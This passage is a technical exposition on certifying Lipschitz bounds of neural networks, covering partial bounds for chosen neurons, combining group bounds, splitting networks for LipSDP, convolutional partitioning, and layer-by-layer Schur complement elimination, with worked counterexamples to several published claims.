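Column k of W_(p+1) holds the weights leading out of neuron k in layer p. Row j of W_q holds the weights leading into neuron j in layer q. Write W[:, K] for the columns of W that belong to K, and W[J, :] for the rows that belong to J. For the part from layer 2 to layer 5, the test matrix becomes

```
[ I + αβ AᵀΛ_3A     −m AᵀΛ_3                 0            ]
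[ −m Λ_3A           Λ_3 + αβ W_4ᵀΛ_4W_4      −m W_4ᵀΛ_4   ]
[ 0                 −m Λ_4W_4                Λ_4 − F BᵀB  ]

with A = W_3[:, K] and B = W_5[J, :].
```

The identity block in the corner of the matrix now has one row for each neuron in K. The matrix keeps all the neurons of layers 3 and 4, with their multipliers, because a change in K can reach J through any of them. With 100 neurons per layer and five neurons in K, the matrix has 205 rows instead of 300. The choice of J doesn't affect the matrix's size. Software can compute the bound by treating W_3[:, K], W_4 and W_5[J, :] as the weights of a separate network.

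The theorem in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* keeps all of Λ_(q−1), as the matrix above does with Λ_4. But the paper's description of its algorithms mistakenly restricts Λ_(q−1) to the entries in J as well. J indexes neurons in layer q, while Λ_(q−1) belongs to layer q−1. The restricted block usually has the wrong size, so the code would stop with an error.

Deleting neurons from layer q−1 to make the sizes match is worse, because the certified bound can then be too small. For example, suppose a network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and 3, and two outputs, where the first output copies the second hidden neuron and the second output copies the first hidden neuron. The first output is ReLU(3x), which has Lipschitz constant 3. Trimming the hidden layer to J = {1} keeps only the first hidden neuron, which has no connection to the first output, so the test would certify bounds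 arbitrarily close to zero. Xu and Sivaranjani's local method avoids this mistake because its procedure for single neurons trims only the row of the weight matrix.

### Why a smaller selection never has a worse bound

If some multipliers and some F pass the test for all of layers p and q, they also pass it for any K and J.

Choosing K deletes the rows and columns of the matrix that belong to the other neurons of layer p. The deleted rows and columns have the same positions, so the remaining matrix is a principal submatrix. If the full matrix gives Q ≥ 0 for every stacked vector of differences, this includes vectors with zeros in the deleted positions. The two matrices give the same Q on those vectors, so the smaller matrix has no negative eigenvalue either.

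Choosing J makes the test subtract less. Let J′ be the neurons of layer q outside J. Then

```
W_qᵀW_q = W_q[J, :]ᵀ W_q[J, :] + W_q[J′, :]ᵀ W_q[J′, :],
```

and dropping J′ amounts to adding F·W_q[J′, :]ᵀW_q[J′, :] back to the last block. This term has no negative eigenvalue, so the matrix still passes. The best F for the selection is therefore at least as large as the best F for the whole layers, and the best bound is at most as large. The same argument shows that shrinking K or J further never makes the best bound worse.

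Reusing the old multipliers is valid, but solving again can give a much smaller bound. The two-channel network from the first section, with W_1 = diag(2, 0.5) and W_2 = diag(0.5, 2), shows this. Its certificate for all inputs and outputs has multipliers 1/2 and 8 and gives L = 1. For the effect of the first input on the second output, the test matrix is

```
[  1      −λ_1     0         ]
[ −λ_1    λ_1      0         ]
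[  0      0        λ_2 − 4F  ]
```

With the old multipliers, F can rise to 2, so L is about 0.71. But λ_2 no longer has a limit, and raising it allows an arbitrarily large F and an arbitrarily small L. This is correct because no path leads from the first input to the second output. A solver will report that F has no maximum. The missing identity in the printed theorem produces the same result, so it is worth checking that the chosen outputs don't depend on the chosen inputs.

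This proof compares the best certificates. Methods that fix the multipliers layer by layer, such as ECLipsE, don't always find the best certificate, so a new run for a subset might give a larger bound than the old multipliers do. Both bounds are valid, so one can keep the smaller.

### Differences and other combinations of outputs

The bound extends to linear combinations of the outputs of layer q. Let C be any matrix with one column for each neuron of layer q, and replace W_q by CW_q in the last block. The same proof then bounds ‖CΔv_q‖, the change in the combinations that C defines. Choosing the neurons in J is the special case where C consists of the rows of the identity matrix that belong to J. To study the difference between outputs a and b, let C be a single row with 1 in position a, −1 in position b and zeros elsewhere.

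This difference matters for a classifier because it picks the class with the highest score, so its answer changes only if another score catches up. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) divide the gap between the two highest scores by √2·L, where L is a bound for the whole vector of scores. No input change smaller than the result can alter the answer. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* instead uses a separate Lipschitz bound for the difference between the highest score and each of the others. It divides each gap by its own bound and takes the smallest ratio.

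With the matrix test, bounding each combination of outputs separately never gives a shorter guaranteed distance than using the bound L for the whole output. The matrix CᵀC has no eigenvalue above ‖C‖², so a certificate with value F for the whole output also works for CW_q with value F/‖C‖². The best bound for the combination is therefore at most ‖C‖·L. For a difference of two scores, ‖C‖ = √2, which is the factor in Brau and colleagues' formula.

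The gain can be large when two scores rise and fall together. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden neuron z = ReLU(x), and two scores, 3z and 2z. The bound for both scores together is √13, or about 3.6, while the bound for their difference, z, is 1. At x = 2 the scores are 6 and 4, so the gap is 2. Dividing the gap by √2·√13 guarantees that the answer stays the same for changes in x of up to 0.39. Dividing it by 1 instead gives 2, the exact distance to x = 0, where the scores tie. Bounding the differences takes more computation, because a classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of scores and each pair needs its own bound.

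### The rest of the layer has to stay fixed

When K is only part of layer p, the bound holds only under a restriction on the layer's other neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani omit this condition and state their inequality for any possible values of the chosen neurons, so it is false as worded.

Let v = z_1 + z_2 and K = {1}. The test gives L = 1. Raising z_2 by 1 with z_1 fixed changes the output by 1, although the change in K is zero. No finite L satisfies the inequality here, so the problem is in the statement rather than the value of the bound.

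The gap in the proof is at the first layer after the cut. Let R be the neurons of layer p outside K. Then

```
Δv_(p+1) = W_(p+1)[:, K] (Δz_p)_K + W_(p+1)[:, R] (Δz_p)_R,
```

but the matrix test contains only the term with K. The missing term vanishes if the neurons in R keep their values. The correct statement is therefore

```
‖(Δv_q)_J‖ ≤ L · ‖(Δz_p)_K‖     whenever (Δz_p)_R = 0.
```

A global bound doesn't depend on the values at which the neurons in R stay fixed, because they contribute a constant to v_(p+1), which cancels just as a bias does. Choosing the output set J doesn't require any neurons to stay fixed, since ignoring an output doesn't affect the others.

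*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), which studies the complexity of narrow networks, includes a network with two inputs. Its Lipschitz bound is 1 for one input and 4^(n²+1) for the other, where n is a size parameter. The proof of the larger bound correctly begins by fixing the input with the smaller bound. For n = 3, the bounds are 1 and about a million, so a small bound for one input doesn't limit how much the output can change when the other input changes too.

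A single linear layer with weights W = (3, 4), so that v = 3z_1 + 4z_2, shows how the bounds for one neuron and for both are related. With no hidden neurons in between, the test matrix is just the identity minus F times the product of the chosen weights:

```
K = {1}:      1 − 9F ≥ 0                      F = 1/9      L = 3
K = {2}:      1 − 16F ≥ 0                     F = 1/16     L = 4
K = {1, 2}:   [ 1 − 9F    −12F    ]
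              [ −12F      1 − 16F ]           F = 1/25     L = 5
```

The 2-by-2 matrix has determinant 1 − 25F, which gives the last line. A change of 0.6 in z_1 and 0.8 in z_2 has length 1 and raises v by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the bound of 5 is exact. This increase is more than eight times the change in z_1, which doesn't contradict the bound of 3 for K = {1} because z_2 changed as well.

### Combining the bounds of several groups

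A layer with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to solve a semidefinite program for each. Bounds for a few groups of neurons are enough to derive bounds for the unions of those groups.

Let K_1 and K_2 be two groups with no neuron in common, with bounds L_1 and L_2 for the same outputs. To change both groups, first change K_1 while K_2 keeps its old values, then change K_2 while K_1 keeps its new ones. Each step meets the condition that the rest of the layer stays fixed. By the triangle inequality, the total change in the output is at most the sum of the two steps:

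```
‖Δv‖ ≤ L_1·‖Δz_K1‖ + L_2·‖Δz_K2‖ ≤ √(L_1² + L_2²) · ‖Δz‖.
```

Here Δz is the change in both groups together, and the second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. If the groups overlap, removing the shared neurons from one group doesn't increase its bound, so the rule still holds.

The form to use depends on how one limits the change. If each group may change by up to 1, the output can change by up to L_1 + L_2. If the whole change has length at most 1, the limit is √(L_1² + L_2²). With W = (3, 4), these limits are 7 and 5, both exact. It may be that no input to the network produces the point between the two steps. Global bounds still cover that point, but with local bounds this argument works only if the point lies in the stated region.

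Bounds for output groups combine in a similar way. If J_1 and J_2 have no neuron in common, the squared change in their union is the sum of the squared changes in each group, so √(L_1² + L_2²) is again a bound for the union.

The combined bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. In the two-channel network, each input alone has a bound of 1 for the pair of outputs, so the combined bound is √2, but the true constant is 1. With g groups, the combined bound is at most √g times the best bound from the matrix test for the union, because no group's best bound exceeds the union's.

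Bounds for individual pairs of groups can do better. Put them in a table T whose entry T_jk bounds the effect of input group k on output group j. The triangle inequality gives

```
‖Δv_Jj‖ ≤ T_j1·‖Δz_K1‖ + T_j2·‖Δz_K2‖ + …
```

for every output group j. Together these inequalities mean that the spectral norm ‖T‖ is a Lipschitz bound for all the groups at once. For the two-channel network T is the identity matrix, so the bound is 1, the exact constant. When every group is a single neuron, T also bounds each entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs. But it takes 10,000 separate bounds to fill the table for two layers of 100 neurons.

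### Changes that no input can produce

At the input layer, it often makes sense to change only some values, since one sensor can drift while the others stay accurate. Gupta et al. (2022), in *Multivariate Stability of Neural Networks*, give another reason to select inputs. Tables of data often mix measurements with labels such as a country. A small change to a label may have no meaning, so an analyst may want to leave those labels out of K.

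Neurons in a hidden layer, by contrast, all depend on the same input. Changing the input usually changes the activations of many of them at once, and there may be no input change that affects only the neurons in K. A partial bound at a hidden layer therefore describes the effect of directly overwriting the activations in K, as a hardware fault or deliberate tampering might.

Two identical neurons show how far this can be from the effect of the input. Let

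```
z_1 = z_2 = ReLU(x)     and     v = z_1 − z_2.
```

The output is zero for every x, so the input has no effect. The bound from z_1 to v is still 1, as is the bound from z_2 to v, and the bound for both neurons together is √2. All three bounds are tight. For example, overwriting z_1 with a value higher by 1 changes v by 1. The bounds limit how much v can change when the neurons are overwritten directly, rather than when x changes.

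Starting the test at the input doesn't fully solve the problem. With both multipliers equal to 2 and F = 1,

```
Q = (Δx − Δz_1 − Δz_2)²,
```

so the test gives a bound of 1 for the map from x to v, although the true constant is 0. No better certificate exists. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) in the first section, the slope constraints treat each neuron separately, so they allow one to follow the input while the other stays at zero.

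If the possible directions of change are known, the test can be restricted to them by replacing W_(p+1) with W_(p+1)U, where the columns of U have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The bound then covers only changes Δz_p that are linear combinations of these columns. Choosing the neurons in K is the special case where the columns of U are columns of the identity matrix. In the example, x can only move z_1 and z_2 by equal amounts, so U is the single column (1, 1)/√2. The weights (1, −1) cancel in this direction, and the bound drops to 0. Using such a U requires a proof that no other direction can occur, which is rarely as easy as it is for two identical neurons.

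Conversely, the input can have a large effect even when the partial bounds are small. Suppose that 100 neurons all compute ReLU(x) and that v adds their activations with a weight of 0.1 each. The bound is 0.1 for each neuron and √(100 · 0.01) = 1 for the whole layer. But v = 10·ReLU(x), so the Lipschitz constant of v with respect to x is 10. This is because the input moves all 100 neurons together, so a change of 1 in x can become a change of length 10 in the layer.

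### Other definitions of a partial bound

Gupta et al. avoid fixing the unselected inputs outright and make changes to them expensive instead. For a group K of the network's inputs, with R the remaining inputs, they choose a number ε between 0 and 1 and look for the smallest θ with

```
‖Δv‖² ≤ θ² · ( ‖Δz_K‖² + ‖Δz_R‖²/ε² ).
```

This inequality holds for all changes, including those in R. At ε = 1 it is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. Gupta et al. call θ a partial Lipschitz constant and prove that, as ε goes to zero, θ falls to the constant for K with all other inputs fixed. For v = z_1 + z_2, K = {1} and ε = 0.1, θ is √1.01, or about 1.005. Raising z_2 alone by 1 no longer causes a contradiction, because the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 101. In the matrix test, it is enough to multiply the columns of W_1 outside K by ε and keep the identity in the corner.

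*Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (2024) also allows both groups to change. It studies networks whose layers are the steps of an iterative algorithm, with a starting point and observed data as the two inputs. Its bound on the squared output change has a separate term for each input. If the starting point is fixed, its term disappears, leaving a bound for the data alone.

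*LipSSM* (2026) defines Lipschitz continuity with one weight matrix for changes in the input and another for changes in the output. Both must be positive definite, meaning that every nonzero change has a positive weighted length. Selections of neurons are therefore limiting cases of this definition, in which the input weights outside K grow without limit and the output weights outside J shrink to zero.

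*A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) keeps more information about direction by replacing the constant with a matrix L inside the norm, so that the output changes by at most ‖L(x − y)‖. For v = z_1 − z_2, a suitable matrix has (1, −1) as its only nonzero row. The bound is then |Δz_1 − Δz_2|, which is zero whenever the two neurons change by the same amount, a cancellation that a single number for each group of neurons cannot capture.

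An experiment by Gupta et al. shows what partial bounds add to a bound for the whole network. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 ReLU neurons to imitate the function

```
f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + 100·x_3 − x_2²
```

for inputs between −50 and 50, where its partial constants are easy to calculate. One network had ordinary training. For the other they used spectral normalization, which caps the spectral norm of each weight matrix, and adjusted the cap until the bound for the whole network was close to the function's own constant. They computed the networks' bounds with a semidefinite program.

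| Inputs that change | Function | Ordinary training | Spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 133.9 | 6.75 |
| x_2 | 100 | 211.7 | 76.3 |
| x_3 | 100 | 299.7 | 136.0 |
| x_1 and x_2 | 100.0 | 229.0 | 102.2 |
| x_2 and x_3 | 141.4 | 314.2 | 141.2 |
| all three | 141.4 | 315.3 | 141.2 |

For all three inputs together, the bound for the network with spectral normalization is 141.2, close to the function's Lipschitz constant of 141.4. The partial bounds show larger differences, with the network's bound nearly seven times the function's constant for x_1 and 36% higher for x_3. These are upper bounds, so the network's actual sensitivity may be lower.

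The rules for combining groups show two problems in the published numbers. One is the function's constant with respect to x_2 and x_3, which Gupta et al. give as 122.5. Combined with the constant of 1 for x_1, that value would limit the constant for all three inputs to about 122.5, but they correctly give the three-input constant as 141.4. The right value for the pair is √(100² + 100²) = 141.4, as in the table above.

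The other problem concerns the network with spectral normalization. Its separate bounds for x_1 and x_2 combine to give a bound of √(6.75² + 76.3²), or about 76.6, for the pair, but the printed bound is 102.2. Either the pair's bound is loose or one of the single bounds is too small. The same mismatch appears in Gupta et al.'s two other versions of the experiment, which add a product of x_1 and x_3 to the function. They conclude that spectral normalization made the network less sensitive to x_2 than the function is, but that conclusion depends on the bound of 76.3, which may be too small.

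## Multiplying the bounds of successive sub-networks

The test matrix grows with every layer, so on a deep network a solver eventually runs out of time or memory. The oldest remedy is to cut the network into consecutive parts, bound each part separately and multiply the results. The tests stay small and can run in parallel, but the combined bound is looser. In published results for random networks, each cut makes it about one and a half times as large.

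### The product rule

Cut a network at layer c. The first part maps z_0 to v_c and has the bound L_1. The second maps z_c to v_N and has the bound L_2. The activation function of layer c lies between them, and β is its steepest slope in absolute value. Then

```
‖Δv_c‖ ≤ L_1 · ‖Δz_0‖
‖Δz_c‖ ≤ β · ‖Δv_c‖
‖Δv_N‖ ≤ L_2 · ‖Δz_c‖
```

and chaining the three lines gives the bound β·L_1·L_2 for the whole network. With s parts there are s − 1 cuts, and the bound is β^(s−1)·L_1·L_2·…·L_s.

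The rule requires everything that reaches the second part to pass through layer c, so the argument fails if a connection skips that layer. Both bounds must use the same norm at layer c, here the Euclidean norm. Both must also cover all of layer c, because a bound for chosen neurons holds only while the rest of their layer stays fixed. If L_2 is a local bound, its region must contain every activation that the first part can produce.

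For ReLU and tanh, β = 1, so the activation at the cut doesn't change the bound. β is larger for SiLU, whose steepest slope is about 1.10, and for GELU, which multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU is steepest at x = √2, with a slope of about 1.13. Cutting a 100-layer network into ten parts makes nine cuts, so leaving out β can make the result too small by a factor of 2.4 for SiLU and 3.0 for GELU. For the sigmoid, β = 1/4, so nine cuts make the bound about 262,000 times smaller than it would be with β = 1.

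### What the product loses

For any two inputs that the network doesn't map to the same point along the way, the overall stretch is a product of three ratios:

```
‖Δv_N‖     ‖Δv_N‖     ‖Δz_c‖     ‖Δv_c‖
―――――――  =  ――――――― ·  ――――――― ·  ―――――――
‖Δz_0‖     ‖Δz_c‖     ‖Δv_c‖     ‖Δz_0‖
```

The ratios on the right are at most L_2, β and L_1. If these are the exact constants of the three maps, their product is the exact constant of the whole network if and only if the same pairs of inputs can bring all three ratios as close as desired to these constants. The product is too large if the pairs that the first part stretches most then differ in a direction that the second part stretches less.

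Two linear parts with no activation between them illustrate how much the product of the bounds can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. If each part stretches one direction by 2 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged, the product is 4. This is exact when both parts stretch the same direction. When the two directions are 45° apart, the true constant is 3.32, and at 90° it is 2. The gap is larger for the two-channel network from the first section, which has a product of 4 and a true constant of 1.

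The product of the bounds can also be too large when the first part is steep only for inputs that it sends to a flat region of the second part. The matrix test with global slope bounds cannot remove this excess even on the uncut network, because it allows every neuron its full range of slopes at every input. Cutting the network therefore loosens the test's bound only by discarding information about direction.

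Bounds between groups of neurons preserve some of that information. Table T_1 contains the bounds from each input group to each group in layer c, and table T_2 contains the bounds from those groups to the output groups. For ReLU, the matrix product T_2T_1 bounds the effect of each input group on each output group, and its spectral norm bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. In the two-channel network, the tables are diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Their product is the identity, so the bound is 1, which is exact. But the tables contain no minus signs, so they miss cancellations within a part. For example, a linear layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has norm √2, but its table of single-neuron bounds consists of four ones and has norm 2. Neither rule is always better, but both are valid, so one can take the smaller result.

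### A product is a certificate for the whole network

The product of two certified bounds corresponds to a particular choice of multipliers in the uncut test. Suppose the two parts have certificates with values F_1 and F_2. Then for all differences, whether or not real inputs produce them,

```
‖Δz_0‖² + S_1 + … + S_(c−1)       ≥ F_1 · ‖Δv_c‖²
‖Δz_c‖² + S_(c+1) + … + S_(N−1)   ≥ F_2 · ‖Δv_N‖²
```

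where S_k is again the weighted sum of the slope constraints in layer k. Neither part contains S_c. Give every neuron in layer c the multiplier 2F_1. For ReLU this makes

```
F_1·‖Δv_c‖² + S_c = F_1·‖Δv_c − Δz_c‖² + F_1·‖Δz_c‖² ≥ F_1·‖Δz_c‖².
```

Now multiply the second certificate by F_1, which only rescales its multipliers, and add everything up:

```
‖Δz_0‖² + (all the slope constraints) ≥ F_1·F_2·‖Δv_N‖².
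```

This is the uncut test with F = F_1F_2, and its bound √(1/F) equals L_1L_2. For slopes between 0 and β, the multiplier 2F_1/β² similarly gives F = F_1F_2/β².

The best bound without cuts is therefore at most the product of the sub-networks' bounds, and adding cuts never lowers the best bound. Cutting at every layer gives the norm product, so the best LipSDP bound is at most the norm product at any depth. This extends the first section's result for one hidden layer.

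The derivation also shows that the slack comes from using one multiplier for all the neurons at the cut, which reduces the first part to the single number F_1. An uncut test can account for the first layers producing large changes in some directions of layer c and only small ones in others. After a cut, the bound for the second part must allow equally large changes in every direction.

If layer c has a single neuron, its output can change along only one direction, so cutting there does not loosen the bound from the matrix test. The worst difference that the first test allows produces some change in that neuron, and the worst difference for the second part can be rescaled to start from the same change. Together they form a difference for the uncut test that reaches the full product. Narrow layers, such as the bottleneck between an encoder and a decoder, are therefore natural places to cut,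 although the cut may loosen the bound if the layer has two or more neurons.

### Splitting in LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed splitting the network in the same paper that introduced LipSDP. The parts share no weights, so separate processors can solve their semidefinite programs in parallel. Their description leaves out the activation function at the cut. The bound remains valid for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, and their theory excludes SiLU and GELU anyway because it requires nonnegative slopes.

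They timed the method on networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer, using five-layer parts and a nine-core processor:

| Hidden layers | LipSDP-Neuron (seconds) | LipSDP-Layer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 32.2 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 25.9 |
| 100 | 135.9 | 40.4 |
| 200 | 221.2 | 64.9 |
| 500 | 707.6 | 216.5 |

Bounding the largest network, which has 50,000 hidden neurons, took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and just under 4 minutes with one per layer. Both times grow slightly more than fivefold from 100 to 500 layers, so computation time is roughly proportional to depth. In a further test, they split a network with 100 hidden layers and normally distributed random weights into parts with six hidden layers each, and bounded its Lipschitz constant with both variants. They present this test as a demonstration of scalability, not as a measurement of how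 much splitting loosens the bound.

Without splitting, the time grows much faster. Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipSDP-Neuron on whole networks with 60 neurons per layer, which took 28 seconds for 10 layers, 211 seconds for 20 and 417 seconds for 25. The time grows roughly as the cube of the depth, since going from 10 to 25 layers multiplied it by 15, and 2.5³ is 15.6. On that trend, a 70-layer network would take more than two and a half hours. If growth is cubic, splitting a network into s equal parts divides the total computation by s², and running each part on its own processor divides the waiting time by s³.

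### The measured cost of a cut

Measuring how much splitting a network loosens its Lipschitz bound requires split and unsplit bounds for the same networks. The appendix of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* contains both, although Xu and Sivaranjani don't compare them. They generated random networks with ELU, an activation function that is linear for positive numbers and levels off for negative ones, and split them into ten-layer parts for LipSDP-Neuron.

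The uncut bounds come from GLipSDP, a method by Pauli and colleagues that solves the same test in a layer-by-layer form. It can stand in for uncut LipSDP-Neuron because the two agree to all three printed decimals on each of the 20 smaller networks, with 5 to 25 layers, on which Xu and Sivaranjani ran both. For 60 neurons per layer the larger networks give:

| Layers | Cuts | Split bound | Uncut bound | Ratio | Ratio per cut |
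|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1.289 | 0.577 | 2.23 | 1.49 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.239 | 0.078 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 4 | 24.916 | 5.321 | 4.68 | 1.47 |
| 60 | 5 | 24.717 | 3.410 | 7.25 | 1.49 |
| 70 | 6 | 1760.327 | 200.713 | 8.77 | 1.44 |

The bounds are as published, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The ratio per cut is the nth root of the whole ratio, where n is the number of cuts.

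Each cut loosens the bound by about the same factor, almost regardless of how long the parts are. The norm product cuts the same five networks at every layer, which makes 29 cuts in the shallowest and 69 in the deepest. Its ratio to the uncut bound corresponds to a geometric mean of 1.47 or 1.48 per cut in every network. So for this kind of network, the number of cuts largely determines how much the bound loosens, and the parts should be as long as the solver can manage. At 60 layers, splitting the network into six parts of ten layers loosens the bound by a factor of 7.2. Three parts of 20 would loosen it by a factor of about 2.2, and twelve parts of five by about 70. If the same rate applied to LipSDP's 500-layer network, its 99 cuts would have loosened the bound by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

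Wider networks seem to behave similarly. For 80 neurons per layer and 30 layers, the uncut bound is 1.657 and the split bound is 3.607, a ratio of 2.18, or about 1.48 for each of the two cuts. For the other networks with 80 or more neurons per layer, GLipSDP gave no bound within the one-hour time limit, but the norm product can still be compared with the split bound. At 70 layers, the norm product has 63 more cuts than the split bound and is larger by a factor of 1.46 or 1.47 per extra cut at widths of 80, 100 and 120.

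These results come from one network of each size, with random weights scaled so that every layer's norm lies between 0.8 and 2.5. Training can align neighbouring layers, in which case splitting the network would loosen the bound less, or it can do the opposite. The ratios also compare two upper bounds, so a split bound may exceed the true constant by a larger factor than the ratio shown.

Splitting the network keeps most of the matrix test's improvement over the norm product. For the 70-layer network with 60 neurons per layer, the norm product is about 7 × 10¹³, so the difference between 1,760 and 201 is small by comparison. Using fewer multipliers to save time loosens the bound more than splitting does. On the five networks in the table, split LipSDP-Layer gave bounds 5 to 28 times as large as those of split LipSDP-Neuron. ECLipsE keeps the network whole but fixes the multipliers one layer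 at a time, and its bounds were 1.6 to 5.2 times as large as those of split LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 large networks. On these networks, optimizing the multipliers of ten layers together tightened the bounds more than keeping the network whole did.

The split runs used three parallel workers. With 60 neurons per layer, they took 109 to 173 seconds, except at 60 layers, where the run took 728 seconds. GLipSDP took 127 to 634 seconds. At 70 layers, the split run took 173 seconds and GLipSDP took 563, so if all three workers were busy throughout, splitting reduced the waiting time but hardly reduced the total computation. The advantage is clearer for wider networks, with split LipSDP-Neuron finishing every network with 80 to 120 neurons per layer in 4 to 27 minutes.

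Xu and Sivaranjani also report that, at 40 layers and 100 neurons, their own bound is more than 10⁷ times tighter than split LipSDP-Neuron, though the figures in their appendix give a ratio of 8.6 million. Their bound is local and covers only inputs within distance 1 of a chosen point, while the LipSDP bound covers all inputs. Cutting the network explains little of the gap, since three cuts at the usual rate account for a factor of about 3.

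### Splitting wide layers

Cutting a network between layers doesn't help when two neighbouring layers are already too large for the solver, as often happens in networks for images. Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, divide such networks by width as well as depth, a method they call dynamic convolutional partition.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image. Each output value depends only on a small patch of the input, so a square of outputs depends on a slightly larger square of inputs. Sulehman and Mu's method relies on this. They divide the height and width of the last layer's output into d pieces each, which gives d² blocks that don't overlap. For each block, they trace back the neurons in earlier layers that can affect it and treat these as a small network of their own.

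For example, two layers with 5 × 5 filters and one channel turn a 32 × 32 image into a 28 × 28 one and then a 24 × 24 one. The test matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, which makes 32² + 28² = 1,808 rows. With d = 2, there are four blocks, each with 12 × 12 outputs that depend on 16 × 16 hidden neurons and 20 × 20 inputs. Each block's matrix has 656 rows, so under the cubic law its test takes about a twentieth of the time of the full test. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and the image has no padding, blocks of equal size also have the same weights, so one test would be enough for all four.

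An automatic search chooses the cuts. It starts at the last layer with d = 2 and tries different divisions of the output until the largest block fits under a limit on matrix size. If no division fits, it raises d. It then extends the blocks backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until they reach the limit, and starts a new part there. On a 20-core machine with 120 GB of memory, Sulehman and Mu set the limit at 1,400 rows.

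If L_ij is the bound for the block in row i and column j of the grid, they combine the blocks of one part by the formula

```
L = ( sum of L_ij⁴ over all blocks )^(1/4)
```

and multiply the results for successive parts. They prove no limit on how much the partition loosens the bound, and name such a guarantee as a goal for future work.

The experiments used LipSDP-Neuron for the blocks. On random networks with seven convolutional layers and 1 to 14 channels, dividing by both width and depth cut solver time by 55% on average compared with dividing by depth alone, and the bounds were similar. Increasing the number of parts from two to five generally loosened the bound, as expected from the product rule. Smaller values of d gave tighter bounds, and so did dividing the output unevenly, though the larger blocks then took longer.

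They also tested two trained image classifiers that were too large for LipSDP:

| Network | Norm product | Partitioned bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1, trained on MNIST digits | 91.31 | 65.84 | 864 |
| CNN2, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.73 × 10⁸ | 1.48 × 10⁶ | 445 |

CNN2 is the larger network but took less time, which Sulehman and Mu attribute to its smaller blocks and to running them in parallel.

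### The formula for combining blocks can be too small

The output blocks don't overlap, but their inputs do. The proof in Sulehman and Mu gives each block its own copy of the shared inputs, so it bounds a network with more inputs than the real one. A change in a shared pixel counts several times in the length of the copied input but only once in the length of the real input. Bounding the network with copies therefore doesn't prove the same bound for the real one.

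A 3 × 3 image and a single 2 × 2 filter of ones are enough for a counterexample. The layer has four outputs, each the sum of four neighbouring pixels. With d = 2 every output is its own block and has the constant √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so the formula gives (4 · 2⁴)^(1/4), or about 2.83. Now change the image by

```
1  2  1
2  4  2
1  2  1
```

This change has length 6. Every output rises by 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, so the change in the output has length 18. The layer stretches the input change by a factor of 3, which is more than the formula gives.

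The repair is to count how many blocks share a pixel. For any change in the image, the squared change in the output is at most the sum of L_ij² times the squared change in that block's inputs. If no input feeds more than r blocks, each input appears at most r times in this sum, and therefore

```
L = √r · (largest L_ij)
```

is a valid bound. In the example r = 4, because the middle pixel feeds all four blocks, and the bound is 2 · 2 = 4. One can also correct a published value without knowing the separate L_ij. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, multiplying the original formula by r^(1/4) always gives a valid bound.

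For CNN1, this correction removes the reported gain. Its convolutional layers turn a 28 × 28 image into five channels of 24 × 24 and then five of 20 × 20. The largest block matrix that Sulehman and Mu report has 1,304 rows, which is exactly the size for a block of 10 × 10 outputs, since such a block depends on 5 · 14² hidden neurons and 18² pixels. If the search worked as they describe, the output was split in half in each direction, and the 64 pixels in the middle of the image feed all four blocks. The correction factor of 4^(1/4) = √2 raises the bound from 65.84 to 93.1, slightly above the norm product of 91.31. The true constant may well be below 65.84, but the published argument doesn't prove it. For CNN2, the partitioned bound is 252 times smaller than the norm product, so a factor of √2 for each of a few parts would leave most of the improvement.

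With many blocks, the repaired rule can be tighter than the original formula. If all d² blocks have the same bound, the original formula multiplies it by √d, while the repaired rule multiplies it by √r. As long as the blocks are large compared with their overlap, r stays at 4, so the repaired factor is 2 for every d, which is smaller than √d from d = 5 onwards.

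## Passing a matrix from layer to layer

Splitting a network into two parts loosens the bound because only one number, the first part's Lipschitz bound, is passed to the second part. We can instead pass a matrix that records how far the activations can move in each direction. With such a matrix at every layer, the large test splits into tests the size of a single layer, and for any given multipliers these tests give the same bound as the large one.

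ECLipsE chooses the multipliers one layer at a time, which is fast but usually misses the best combination. GLipSDP and an older method, Chordal-LipSDP, choose them all together, which gives the best bound but takes more computation.

### Eliminating one layer at a time

Assume that all slopes lie between 0 and 1, as for ReLU, so that αβ = 0 and m = 1/2. In the expression Q behind the matrix test, the input difference Δz_0 appears only in ‖Δz_0‖² and in S_1, the weighted slope constraints of the first layer. Completing the square gives

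```
‖Δz_0‖² + S_1 = ‖Δz_0‖² − Δz_0ᵀW_1ᵀΛ_1Δz_1 + Δz_1ᵀΛ_1Δz_1
              = ‖Δz_0 − ½W_1ᵀΛ_1Δz_1‖² + Δz_1ᵀM_1Δz_1,

with M_1 = Λ_1 − ¼ Λ_1W_1W_1ᵀΛ_1.
```

The test requires Q ≥ 0 for every combination of differences. For any given Δz_1, Q is smallest when Δz_0 makes the square zero, and such a Δz_0 always exists. So Q is nonnegative for all differences exactly when it is nonnegative with Δz_1ᵀM_1Δz_1 in place of ‖Δz_0‖² + S_1. M_1 is called a Schur complement, the matrix left after eliminating some variables of a quadratic form in this way.

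The remaining test has one layer fewer and M_1 where the identity used to be. Repeating the step eliminates z_1, then z_2 and so on:

```
M_0 = I
M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i     for i = 1, …, N−1.
```

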